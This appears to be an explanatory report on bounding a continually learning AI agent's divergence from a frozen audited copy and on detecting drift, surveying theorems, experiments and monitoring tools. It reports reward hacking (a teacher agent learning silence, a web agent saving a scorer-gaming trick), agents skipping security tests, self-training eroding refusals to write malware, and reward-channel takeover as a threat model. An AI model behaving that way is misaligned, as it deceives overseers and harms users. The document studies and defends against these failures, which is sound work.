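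KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so an agent can have a small divergence from a model that predicts humans well and still have a large divergence from the humans. Suppose the humans would never send a certain email, but the model gives it a probability of one in a thousand because its training data doesn't rule it out. An agent identical to the model has zero divergence from the model and infinite divergence from the humans. Training the model to predict the humans keeps KL(humans‖model) small, but safety depends on KL(agent‖humans).

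The main theorem concerns new situations. It assumes an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the humans' behaviour. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. The predictor then shifts weight towards the programs that predict the humans well.

For any of these programs, we can write a twin that makes the same predictions until some event happens for the first time, such as the company's test server going offline. From then on, the twin predicts whatever actions would earn the most reward. It needs extra code to recognise the event, calculate the reward and search for the best actions. If that code takes 30 bits, the twin starts with 2⁻³⁰ of the original's weight. The two programs make identical predictions until the event happens, so no amount of earlier data on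 the humans' behaviour can distinguish them. When the server goes offline, the predictor still gives the twin at least 2⁻³⁰ of the original's weight.

The same is true of every program in the mixture, so the predictor assigns a probability of at least 2⁻³⁰ to reward-maximising behaviour. An agent can raise that probability to 1 while diverging from the predictor by at most 30 bits, or 21 nats. It can then keep maximising reward for the rest of its life without increasing the divergence.

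Theorem 1 means that once an unprecedented event occurs, some policy can get as close as one likes to the maximum expected reward while keeping its total divergence from the predictor within a fixed limit. This limit is the combined length of the programs that specify the reward, the event and a number tied to the target reward, plus a constant for the search. It doesn't depend on how long the agent keeps acting or how much human data the predictor has seen.

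More data does little to help, because it uses up the simple events very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions absent from enormous datasets. An agent can also wait for such an event, because it uses none of its divergence budget while it imitates the predictor.

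The theorem implies a safety risk only under further assumptions. The reward must be imperfect enough that near-maximal reward means bad behaviour, for instance because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward channel. The agent must also be capable enough to discover this. Even then, training might never find a suitable policy, because the theorem proves only that one exists.

Cohen and colleagues call the constant small, but it has to include the length of a program for search and Bayesian updating. A limit of 20 nats corresponds to about 29 bits, and an ordinary program for those tasks would be far longer. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a limit of 20 nats over an agent's lifetime is unsafe. But an agent that writes ten million tokens, with a limit of 0.002 nats per token, can diverge by 20,000 nats in total, which corresponds to a program of about 3.6 kilobytes.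 The theorem is much more worrying for an agent that works for months than for one that answers a single question.

KL divergence is still a reasonable choice among the alternatives. Cohen and colleagues also analyse total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any event. A cap of 0.05 on that distance would let the agent raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to about 5%. A cap on KL divergence at least ensures that any event with zero probability under the reference also has zero probability under the agent.

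### A teacher who stops talking

To test whether this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The student was the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that was close to the state of the art at the time and had been trained only to predict text. The same model served as the teacher's reference. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier scored how positive it was, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

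They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. So they built the limit on divergence into the network itself, so that the agent could not exceed a total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

The agent learned to leave the teacher's messages empty, because the student tends to reply with an empty message too, and the classifier scores an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent diverged heavily from the reference model in its first few messages to establish the silence. Continuing it then took very little divergence, since a text predictor that has seen several empty messages predicts another. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more rewards into the conversation. With a limit of 10 nats, it couldn't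 guarantee silence, but it used most of the 10 nats trying.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts. It judged the untrained base model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%. It judged the 10-nat agent's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 82.3%.

Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversation without changing the total budget, which halved the allowed divergence from the base model per token. Despite this tighter limit, the agent sent empty messages about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats and more often with 20. They conclude that developers should think about total divergence rather than divergence per token.

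They also point out that e¹⁰ is about 22,000. It is hard to believe that in one of every 22,000 real conversations, a teacher keeps saying nothing while a student apologises for bothering them. The agent is therefore probably more than 10 nats from the people whose writing Mixtral learned to predict, even though it is within 10 nats of Mixtral.

This is good evidence that an agent can use a modest budget to switch a language model into a simple, repetitive pattern, but weaker evidence for the theorem. The authors acknowledge that they didn't test whether reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general, and a silent teacher is very different from an agent that seizes control of its reward. They did only seven training runs and discarded one because the agent had learned too little. No one had trained the base model to behave well, let alone audited it.

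### A reference that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the predictor with a more pessimistic one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This predictor keeps a set of plausible explanations of the trusted person's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that it asks the person for help.

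For example, suppose two explanations remain plausible:

| Action | Explanation A | Explanation B | Average | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the security tests | 0.950 | 0.899 | 0.9245 | 0.899 |
| Skip them | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.0750 | 0.050 |
| Delete the database | 0 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.051 |

A limit of 7.6 nats on divergence from the average would let an agent raise the probability of deleting the database from 0.0005 to 1, but no finite limit on divergence from the pessimistic version would let it delete the database at all.

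The guarantee holds only if the true explanation is in the set, which the method can ensure with high probability if the true explanation was among the original candidates. The pessimistic probability of every action is then no higher than the trusted person's, so any agent within 10 nats of the pessimistic reference is also within 10 nats of the person. Using the ordinary predictor as the reference doesn't guarantee this. The 2021 paper also proves that requests for help become rarer over time.

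No one has built this, because the ideal version has to consider every computable explanation. How to approximate it is an open problem. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a start, but they are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant explanations. Even a perfect version would sometimes stop and wait for a person. The guarantee is also still a KL budget, so the percentages in the first table still apply to an action that the trusted person would take once in a billion times.

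A related method does run on existing models. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine several models without knowing which of them are safe. With just the frozen copy and the learning agent, it would work like this:

1. Pick one of the two at random and have it write an output.
2. Compute the probability that each model gives to that output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the lower of the two divided by their average.
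4. If the output fails, try again, and give no answer after R failures.

The chance of a harmful output is then at most R times the chance from whichever model is safer, for any definition of harm. If R is 100, a harmful output with a one-in-a-billion chance from the copy has at most a one-in-ten-million chance, as with the quantilizer.

The drawback is also similar. If the agent always uses a solution that the copy would find once in a thousand attempts, the combined system gives no answer about 90% of the time. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and that the guarantee covers one prompt at a time. Their experiments use synthetic distributions and image generation, so no one knows how the method would perform on long agent rollouts. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), excludes models that look unsafe for a given task,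 but it assumes that safe models outnumber unsafe ones, which can't be true with only one copy and one agent.

### Objections from readers

The published replies to Cohen and colleagues are mostly informal arguments, and no one seems to have repeated the teacher experiment with a newer model. In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objects that the plan works only until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another argues that rewards generalise further than behaviour, since a person can recognise that a cure for malaria is good even if they would never have thought of many of the steps towards it. Cohen and colleagues partly concede this, since they promise only "decently-superhuman performance". The objection is serious for a learning agent because people want it to improve on its January copy.

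A third commenter compares the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a classifier fail. Defences sometimes examine an image at several scales, so perhaps a KL limit should apply to a summary of the rollout as well as to its tokens. This fits a view in another forum thread, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, that the KL penalty keeps sentences natural but does little to restrain long-term plans.

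The suggestion is untested, but the mathematics gives it some support. The first step of the proof above shows that a summary can never diverge more than the full text, and it may diverge much less. If most of the agent's 20 nats come from naming variables in the company's style, the divergence in which tools it calls might be a hundredth of a nat. A separate, much smaller limit on the divergence in tool calls could then rule out far more harm without stopping the agent from learning the style. But someone would have to choose the summary well, because only the larger limit would cover a harm that it leaves out.

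### When the copy has passed an audit

In the theorem, people trust the humans, and the model only approximates them. With a frozen copy, developers trust the model itself because it has passed an audit, so it doesn't need to match anyone else. If the audit had established that q is one in a billion, the bound would apply directly.

But audits can't establish anything like that. If auditors run 10,000 rollouts and see no wiped databases, the usual statistical rule (three divided by the number of trials) lets them say with 95% confidence that q is below 0.03%. If q is 0.03%, a budget of 1 nat permits a rate of up to 21% by the formula, and 10 nats permits any rate. A cap of 100 on the ratio would still keep the rate below 3%. Showing that q is below one in a billion would take about three billion clean rollouts.

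Those figures hold only if the test rollouts resemble real use. The argument about unprecedented events suggests that they won't always, since the copy's behaviour in the audit may be a poor guide to its behaviour on the day the test server first goes offline. Ordinary audits sample directly from the predictor, and Cohen and colleagues note that simple misbehaviour rarely appears in such samples, although an agent in training can still seek it out.

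Auditors don't have to wait for the copy to produce a rare harmful rollout. They can write one themselves and calculate the probability that the copy assigns to it, even if that is one in a trillion. This gives only a minimum for q, because there are countless ways to wipe a database and the probabilities of all of them add to q.

Safety training may also have pushed the copy's harmful tendencies well below those of a raw text predictor such as Mixtral. The teacher experiment suggests a way to study how far below. Auditors could take a disposable version of the copy and reward it for causing a specific harm, training it under the same budget as the real agent. If it learns to cause the harm within 10 nats, a 10-nat budget doesn't rule out that harm. Failure would be weaker evidence that the budget does, because a better training method might succeed.

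## What does comparing the agent with its frozen copy reveal?

An agent can learn both good and bad things within a divergence budget. To find out what it has learned, engineers can compare the answers it and the frozen copy give to the same test prompts. They can also compare the probabilities the two models assign to the same text, or their activations, which are the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes a token. A company that holds both sets of weights can make all three comparisons, but an outside evaluator with only a chat window can compare only the answers.

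### The same questions, months apart

To compare answers, engineers write a fixed set of prompts, collect replies from both models, and have a person, a program or a third model score them. This requires generating and scoring thousands of replies. The method can only find faults that one of the prompts brings out.

Small differences are easy to misread, because an LLM picks its tokens partly at random and the January copy won't always answer the same prompt the same way. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, borrows two methods from laboratory measurement: comparing a model with itself to see how large a difference chance alone produces, and training versions of the model on known amounts of bad data to see how small a change the test can detect. If the rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9% with 1,000 answers from each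 model, that is four misaligned answers against nine, which could easily be chance.

Kaplan fine-tuned (trained further) two small open models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. Training on the harmful advice made the models more willing to seek resources for themselves and to comply with harmful requests. In a preliminary run covering seven traits, two shifted clearly but the overall score did not, so a company that tracked only an overall safety score would have missed the drift.

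One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a version trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. The same weights gave steadily worse answers with reasoning off as the harmful share rose. The model's written reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers, so it wasn't hiding bad intentions. Engineers should compare the agent and the copy in both modes, particularly if the company might turn reasoning off to save money.

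Comparing the agent with its frozen copy makes the scorer's faults less serious. A lenient scorer is lenient with both models, so most of its bias cancels out, unless the agent has changed only in ways the scorer can't detect. But an agent may get better at recognising tests as it learns, and the comparison would then understate its drift.

### What self-training did to refusals

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compares agents before and after they improve themselves. Four of the models had learned through Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems, tries to solve them, and earns a reward when running the code confirms its answers. Each cell gives the starting model's score, then the score after self-training. A higher score means a safer model.

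| Starting model | HarmBench, safe answers | SALAD-Bench, safe answers | RedCode-Gen, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| 14B base | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| 7B coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| 14B coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

The first two benchmarks contain harmful requests of many kinds, and RedCode-Gen contains 160 requests for malicious software. The 7B coder refused 50 of these before self-training and one afterwards. Every model got worse on every benchmark, including SALAD-Bench, which has about 21,000 prompts. The smallest drop on HarmBench was 18 of its 400 prompts, which would be weak evidence on its own.

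Safety fell even though the self-generated problems contained nothing explicitly harmful, so screening the training data for harmful content would have missed the damage that a comparison with the starting model revealed. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training and tested the model every ten steps, they found a gradual decline, with no single bad update to undo. A later round of safety training raised the 7B base model's HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still short of the original 64.0%.

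SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising on tasks like those it recently failed, showed a similar decline. It completed unsafe actions in 55.3% of test cases after self-training, up from 39.5%. On phishing websites the rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4%, though on CAPTCHA tasks it fell from 44.4% to 12.5%. The original agent refused to put a horrific picture into an ordinary video to startle people on social media, but the self-trained agent did it.

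An agent can become less safe without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to arrange calls to a model, to optimise a workflow for ordinary coding problems over 20 rounds. The workflow began as a single call and ended as three independent attempts followed by a step that chose among them. Refusals on RedCode-Gen fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The choosing step tended to pick the more detailed solution, and working malware is more detailed than a harmless simulation of it.

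As with a change of notes, the model inside AFlow would show no divergence from a frozen copy given the same prompt. To catch this kind of change, the company has to save January's workflow along with January's weights and compare the two complete systems. (An agent with written memory needs a further comparison, with and without its notes.)

None of these starting models was an audited copy, and the base models had probably received little safety training to lose. The results show that self-training can erode refusals, but the effect might be larger or smaller in a well-audited agent.

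### The same text, two sets of probabilities

Comparing the two models' probabilities can reveal a change that a few sampled answers would miss. Suppose the January copy skips the security tests on 1% of tickets and the June agent skips them on 20%. If an engineer runs the June agent on five tickets, it has about a one-in-three chance of running the tests every time. But the engineer can see the difference from a single rollout by giving both models its text up to the point of decision and comparing the probabilities they assign to skipping the tests.

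This comparison requires only one pass through the text for each model and no judge. But it needs access to the probabilities and covers only the situations that occur in the chosen text. Someone must also interpret thousands of small differences.

*Diff Mining* (2026) offers a way to summarise the differences between the two models, using text unrelated to the training. At each position, the method subtracts one model's raw score for every possible next token from the other's and keeps the tokens whose scores changed most. It then ranks tokens by how often they were kept. If training has left the agent with a general bias towards certain words, those words should rank highest. A variant sorts the changes into groups, which may help to separate several things the agent learned at once.

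A single divergence figure is much cruder, but it can be a useful warning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They trained some by RL, with no divergence penalty, and others by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, then tested every version on six unrelated benchmarks. The RL versions kept much more of their old ability for the same gain on the new task.

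How much a model forgot depended on how far it had moved from the original, measured by copy-first divergence on the *new* task. To compare this with other explanations, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that had learned to recognise clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. They trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that each measure accounts for.

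| Change measured | R² |
|---|---|
| Copy-first KL divergence | 0.96 |
| Agent-first KL divergence | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Size of activation change | 0.52–0.55 |
| Size of weight change | 0.34–0.58 |

The small network forgot even less than it did with RL when it had supervised training on the correct labels calculated to keep it closest to its original probabilities. This suggests that the distance matters more than the training method. In the language models, the copy-first divergence predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71, a noisier but still strong relationship. No one knows whether this relationship holds in the largest models.

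So if the agent increasingly diverges from its frozen copy on everyday tickets, the company has a reason to test skills that those tickets never use. The company doesn't need a complete list of those skills to notice the divergence.

The *RL's Razor* benchmarks offer little evidence on whether models forget values as they forget abilities. They cover abilities such as common-sense reasoning, coding and following instructions, and one tests truthfulness, but none tests whether a model refuses harmful requests or seeks power. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested values more directly in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They trained four small models on mathematics and coding and measured 15 aspects of alignment, including refusals, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and acceptance of shutdown. Supervised fine-tuning moved the scores by 5.0 percentage points on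 average and RL by 1.5. The smaller change under RL agrees with *RL's Razor*, but the RL runs included an anchor to the starting model, so the gap isn't due to RL alone.

Adding a divergence penalty to supervised fine-tuning also reduced the change. In two of the models, raising β from zero to 0.5 cut the average shift from 4.7 points to 2.3. So divergence does seem somewhat related to how much a model's values change.

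Comparing the agent with its frozen copy doesn't show whether the agent has changed for the better. After supervised fine-tuning, 28 of 60 alignment measurements had improved and 30 had worsened. The penalty pulled both the improvements and the declines back towards the starting model. RL tends to cause less forgetting, but that doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its refusals. Absolute-Zero also rewards a model for its own outputs, and the 7B coder lost nearly all its refusals of malicious-code requests.

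### Looking inside the models

*RL's Razor* found that the overall size of the activation change predicted forgetting poorly. Engineers can learn more from the direction in which the activations moved.

Anthropic researchers introduced *persona vectors* in 2025 for this purpose. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automated process can find this direction from a plain description of the trait. The model gives some answers that show the trait and some that don't, and the difference between the two groups' average activations is the persona vector. Engineers can then measure how far the agent has moved in that direction since January.

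Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the direction for sycophancy is (0.6, 0.8). If the agent's activations have changed by (1, 2), the movement towards sycophancy is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. If they have changed by (4, −3), the overall change is more than twice as large, but the movement towards sycophancy is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. The size of the overall change therefore doesn't measure movement towards a particular trait.

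A similar calculation can flag training examples that are likely to shift a trait, including some that ordinary content filters miss. A company could screen each day's new examples this way before the agent trains on them.

A 2026 successor by Nghiem and colleagues, which Kaplan describes, tracks several traits at once. Its developers built it from four kinds of fine-tuning data and tested it on three others, where it distinguished harmful from harmless training almost perfectly. It detected drift at about the same point in training as the model's answers became measurably worse, so it gave little advance warning. But when Kaplan ran their code on the reasoning model, the internal readings moved steadily with the share of harmful advice, while the answers with reasoning on stayed the same until that share reached 90%.

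For seven traits, Elcock and colleagues also measured how far apart a model's activations were for examples of the trait and examples of its opposite. Changes in this gap correlated with changes in behaviour, with absolute values between 0.57 and 0.95. The correlations for power-seeking, the strongest of the seven, and sycophancy were negative, so engineers would also need behavioural tests to learn whether a wider gap means more or less of a trait.

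All these methods depend on someone naming the trait first. The company could track "cuts corners on security" only if an engineer had thought to build a measure for it.

Finding an unsuspected change requires a more open search. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, propose one that costs very little to run:

1. Give both models 10,000 samples of ordinary web text.
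2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens, and average the differences over all the samples.
3. Translate the average differences into words that the model associates with them.
4. Add the differences back to the fine-tuned model's activations while it writes, which exaggerates whatever it learned.

A model that had learned false facts about baking produced words such as "culinary" in step 3 and recipes in step 4, although the web text was not about baking. Minder and colleagues gave GPT-5 activation results like these, let it ask both models five questions, and asked it what the training had been about. GPT-5 identified the broad subject for 91% of 33 test models, compared with 39% when it had 50 questions but no activation results. It gave a detailed and largely correct description for 30% of the models with the results and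 1% without them.

But all 33 models had trained on very narrow material, which made their subjects unusually easy to identify. Each model could improve its predictions by constantly representing one subject, even where it was irrelevant. When Minder and colleagues mixed an equal amount of ordinary text into the training, GPT-5 could no longer identify the subject reliably. General chat training left few traces or none, and training for a whole professional field left weaker traces than narrow training did. Six months of varied tickets at one company probably fall somewhere in between, and the strongest traces would be of the company's products and libraries rather than its security tests.

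Another method, the *crosscoder*, learns a shared dictionary of internal features from both models' activations and picks out the features that belong mostly to one of them. This requires training an extra network, which can introduce differences that the models don't have. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an example in a toy model with known differences. A pattern that looked like a property of the models appeared with one dictionary size but disappeared in a test with a larger dictionary and fewer true features. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports isolating the effects of narrow fine-tuning without false positives. It also reports a check in which features were activated artificially, and only those the method had selected changed the model's behaviour.

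Even a real difference may not come from the agent's learning, because the two dictionaries may have been trained on different text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how to correct for this by changing the text and the model one at a time and keeping only the features that appear when both have changed.

Another approach, Watch the Weights, subtracts one model's weights from the other's, finds the directions in which training changed each layer most, and flags any prompt that activates one of them unusually strongly. This could help detect a rare trigger that no test prompt contains. It is hard to say which of these methods works best. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that researchers score Watch the Weights on how many triggering prompts it catches, and the method of Minder and colleagues on how well an LLM describes the training, so the two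 methods' published results can't be compared.

### A new library and a skipped test

A divergence score measures how much the agent has changed, not whether anyone wanted the change. Suppose each ticket makes the coding agent choose between a public library and the company's own. The January copy picks the company's library 10% of the time and the June agent 90%. The agent also has to decide whether to run the slow security tests, which the copy skips 10% of the time and the agent 90%. Each change contributes

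0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76 nats.

If a typical ticket involves ten choices of library and one decision about tests, the library choices account for 17.6 of the 19.3 nats of divergence. An engineer who started with the largest source of divergence would spend the first day reading about the library.

Giving the copy the library's documentation before comparing could shrink the expected differences. If this raises its probability of choosing the company's library to 80%, each choice contributes only 0.04 nats, and the decision to skip the tests becomes the largest item on the list. This suggestion is untested. It would also hide any other difference that the documentation explains, such as skipping the security tests if the documentation tells developers they are optional.

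A set of fixed prompts would reveal the habit more directly if one of them included a ticket with slow tests. Somebody would still have to judge the habit, because the copy shows what the audited model would have done, which isn't always what the agent should do now. For example, the company may have moved its security checks to another system in April, in which case the copy is wasting an hour on tests that nobody needs.

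### From snapshots to trajectories

Comparing the June agent with the January copy shows how the two differ, but not how the agent changed in between. In the experiments of Elcock and colleagues, sycophancy sometimes worsened early in supervised training and partly recovered later, while the model's activations kept moving away from their starting values. Testing only the model's answers at the end of training would have understated how much it had changed. In another run, the instruction-following score was 7.4 points below the starting model's at the first checkpoint and 11.8 points below it at the last.

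In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should study these paths. Once agents learn separately for each customer, one release can become thousands of different agents, too many to test after every update.

One proposal is to put a learning system in a sandbox and give it long sequences of simulated work, some of it ordinary and some designed to corrupt it. At regular intervals, evaluators would pause its learning, test its abilities and tendencies, and let it continue. Many such runs would show which states the system can end up in and how often. The results could then train a *predictive monitor*, a model that forecasts an agent's later behavior from its present state and upcoming inputs. A frozen copy would be useful here because engineers could start any number of simulated histories from it, whereas the real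 agent has only one history.

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue for this position without experiments, and they describe two ways it could fail. The first is chaos, in which tiny differences grow until prediction becomes impossible, as in weather forecasting. If a small difference between two agents doubled every week, it would be 67 million times larger after six months. A monitor trained on sandbox runs could then predict very little about a real agent whose history differed slightly.

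The second is that learning may have several stable end states, called attractors, and the sandbox may reach only some of them. If one history in a thousand leads to a bad end state, 100 sandbox runs have about a 90% chance of missing it. An attacker could steer the agent into such a state, and it might stay there long after the attack ended. In both cases, no number of good runs can rule out the problem, though one example would prove it exists.

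Nobody knows how common either problem is in real learning agents. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend measuring this in existing systems, including those that learn only through their context or saved notes. They also suggest choosing learning methods whose updates make similar agents more alike, and stopping an agent from accumulating more experience than the monitor can reliably forecast. Developers would have to accept slower learning, and Pacchiardi and colleagues expect that some won't do so voluntarily.

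## Does the method work when the agent learns through written memory?

If an agent learns only by saving notes, prompts or tools, its weights never change, and its frozen copy is the same model without those files. An engineer can run a task with and without the files, starting from the same state each time, and attribute any consistent difference to the files. Each version needs many runs to rule out chance.

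Comparing the agent with and without its notes is cleaner than comparing two sets of weights, and the cause of any difference is in a folder of readable text. But the underlying model has to stay the same. If the company rents its model from a provider that upgrades it in April, removing the notes in June won't restore the agent as it was in January.

### Finding the note responsible

Suppose the coding agent has learned through notes instead of training, and by June it has 40 of them. It skips the security tests in 60% of rollouts with its notes and in 10% without them. An engineer removes one note at a time and runs the agent 20 times on tickets that call for the tests. The agent still skips the tests about 12 times when any of 39 notes is removed. It skips them only twice when the engineer removes the note that reads "The security suite usually times out, so merge once the unit tests pass."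 This search takes 800 runs. The engineer could instead remove half the notes at a time and keep searching whichever half produces the habit, which would take about six rounds, or 120 runs.

Both searches assume that a single note is responsible. The table gives the rate of skipped tests for two ways a pair of notes might interact.

| Notes present | Either note is enough | Both notes are needed |
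|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| First only | 60% | 10% |
| Second only | 60% | 10% |
| Both | 60% | 60% |

If both notes tell the agent to skip the security tests, removing only one won't stop the habit, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that neither is to blame. If one note says that checks lasting over ten minutes are optional and the other says that the security tests take an hour, the habit depends on both. Removing either note stops it, although each may be harmless by itself.

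Removing every possible pair of notes would take 15,600 runs, and larger combinations soon become impossible to test. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, averages each note's effect over all possible orders of adding the notes. It assigns 25 percentage points to each note in both cases, so the engineer can't use it to decide whether to delete one note or two.

### An assistant with and without its lessons

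Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of comparison on a large scale in *SEABENCH*. Their agent is a personal assistant with 89 files of a fictional user's emails, appointments, finances and health records. In each of 48 sequences, it works through five ordinary tasks, is told whether it completed them, and may revise one kind of file: its standing instructions, its procedures for handling memory, or its tools and skills. The researchers then turn off learning and give it five new tasks, all of which it could complete safely. They give the same five tasks to a paired agent that has learned nothing.

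Across three models, this came to 720 tests. A failure counted only if the paired agent stayed safe and a judge model traced the failure to an earlier update. By that standard, the learning agent failed 316 tests (43.9%) and the paired agent failed none. The learning agent also completed more of the tasks, 47.2% compared with 35.7% for the paired agent.

The zero follows from the design, because the researchers searched for tests that only the learning agent would fail, rewriting each one up to five times. Across all 3,435 attempts, the learning agent failed 1,105 times (32%) and the paired agent, which had no learned files, failed 833 times (24%). This eight-point gap is a better estimate of the harm that learning adds, but it may still be too high because the researchers rewrote the tests to make the learning agent fail. In 242 attempts, only the paired agent failed, so the learned files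 sometimes made the agent safer.

Failures were most common when the agent could change its tools and skills, at 55.8%, compared with 38.8% for standing instructions and 37.1% for memory procedures. One tool it wrote removed sensitive details only on request, when it should have removed them by default. The agent also often turned a rule that suited one task into a standing instruction for all future tasks.

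Das and colleagues can attribute a failure to the learning process as a whole, but not to a particular note or tool. They point out that doing so would require a second agent that differs from the first only in that file. The engineer made this comparison with the 40 notes.

### How much depends on luck

Running the agent with and without the June notes shows the effect of those notes, but not the usual effect of the agent's way of learning, because a second six-month run on the same tickets might have produced different notes.

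Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, ran the learning process three times for each of two methods on web-browsing tasks. Agent Workflow Memory saves step-by-step procedures from successful tasks. ReasoningBank saves lessons from successes and failures, and retrieves the most relevant ones for each new task.

On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks, GPT-5-mini succeeded 54.8% of the time without memory and 56.3% with ReasoningBank, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The benchmark's usual order runs roughly from easy to hard. When the researchers shuffled the tasks in two different ways, success with ReasoningBank fell to 49.8% and 50.7%, lower than with no memory. On a second benchmark, VisualWebArena, shuffling did not reduce success with ReasoningBank.

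Memory also tended to make results vary more between runs. With GPT-5-mini, variation increased in 17 of 24 comparisons. On tasks that used GitLab, a site for managing code, ReasoningBank widened the gap between the best and worst runs from 4.4 to 7.8 points. Two other models showed an increase in only half of the comparisons, so the effect may depend on the model.

One set of notes shows how an agent can turn a one-time workaround into a habit. A task asked whether a driver could get from Pittsburgh Airport to Duquesne University within an hour. The map site's directions failed to load, so the agent took the coordinates from the page's URL, calculated the straight-line distance, multiplied it by 1.3 and answered yes. The scoring program only checked for "yes". The agent then saved the trick as a "robust routing fallback", and the earlier such a note appeared in a run, the more often the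 agent retrieved it later. Ye and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way its designers didn't intend. The case is mild because the agent explained its method openly and the answer was right. A person reading the notes could have spotted the trick, but it would not have shown up in the success rate.

Other notes were useless. The agent kept advising itself to use programming interfaces that its browser-only environment didn't support. Giving the note-writing step the scoring rules, error messages and clearer instructions recovered 31% of the performance lost to shuffling, but the cause of the remaining loss is unknown.

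### Testing an edit before adopting it

A company can also compare the agent with and without a new instruction before the instruction takes effect. The Kicker Research Team's *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) describes such a procedure for a personal health assistant. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, but the procedure covers only changes to the assistant's prompts, while its weights and code stay fixed. In the experiments, the researchers wrote the two risky edits themselves. One encouraged the assistant to accept reasonable offers on its owner's behalf. The other pushed it to empty the inbox, share whatever mailbox details people requested and ask no further questions.

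1. The procedure runs the current and proposed instructions on test cases, including emails that try to redirect the assistant, and repeats any case that fails.
2. It temporarily undoes parts of the edit to find the cause.
3. It tries up to two repairs.
4. It adopts the result only if the measured risk is below a fixed ceiling and no higher than before, and the assistant is still useful enough. Otherwise the current instructions stay.

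The procedure rejected 20 of 21 attempts to adopt the two edits, but eight of those rejections were because the edit was not useful enough. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models in this test, the edits did almost no harm, so the procedure had little danger to detect. The procedure was most valuable with Qwen3-14B, a small open model. With its original instructions, this model committed violations in 21 of 140 attacks, and the two edits raised this to 39 and 55.

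Undoing an edit worked better than adding safety clauses to it. In one group of cases with Qwen3-14B, the first edit raised the violation rate from 30% to 82%. Undoing the edit lowered it to 34%, while adding standard safety clauses left it at 77%. These rates are rough because the procedure chose which cases to run as it ran. On GPT-5.6 Luna, a repair written by another model cut violations from 9 in 84 attacks to none, but a broad rule written by hand did equally well.

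Even in this small setting, undoing parts of the edit identified a cause for only two of the three confirmed failures on GPT-5.6 Luna. Chance or interactions between instructions could explain why it found none for the third.

Deleting a memory was harder than undoing an instruction. The researchers deleted a travel itinerary from the assistant's memory and confirmed that it was gone. After 11 idle minutes it was back, probably because the system had extracted it again from the remaining conversation history and original source. The experiment didn't test the system's more thorough deletion method. To undo what an agent has learned, a company should therefore restore the agent's whole saved state to an earlier date, including any records it could use to recreate the memory.

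### The dispute over notes and weights

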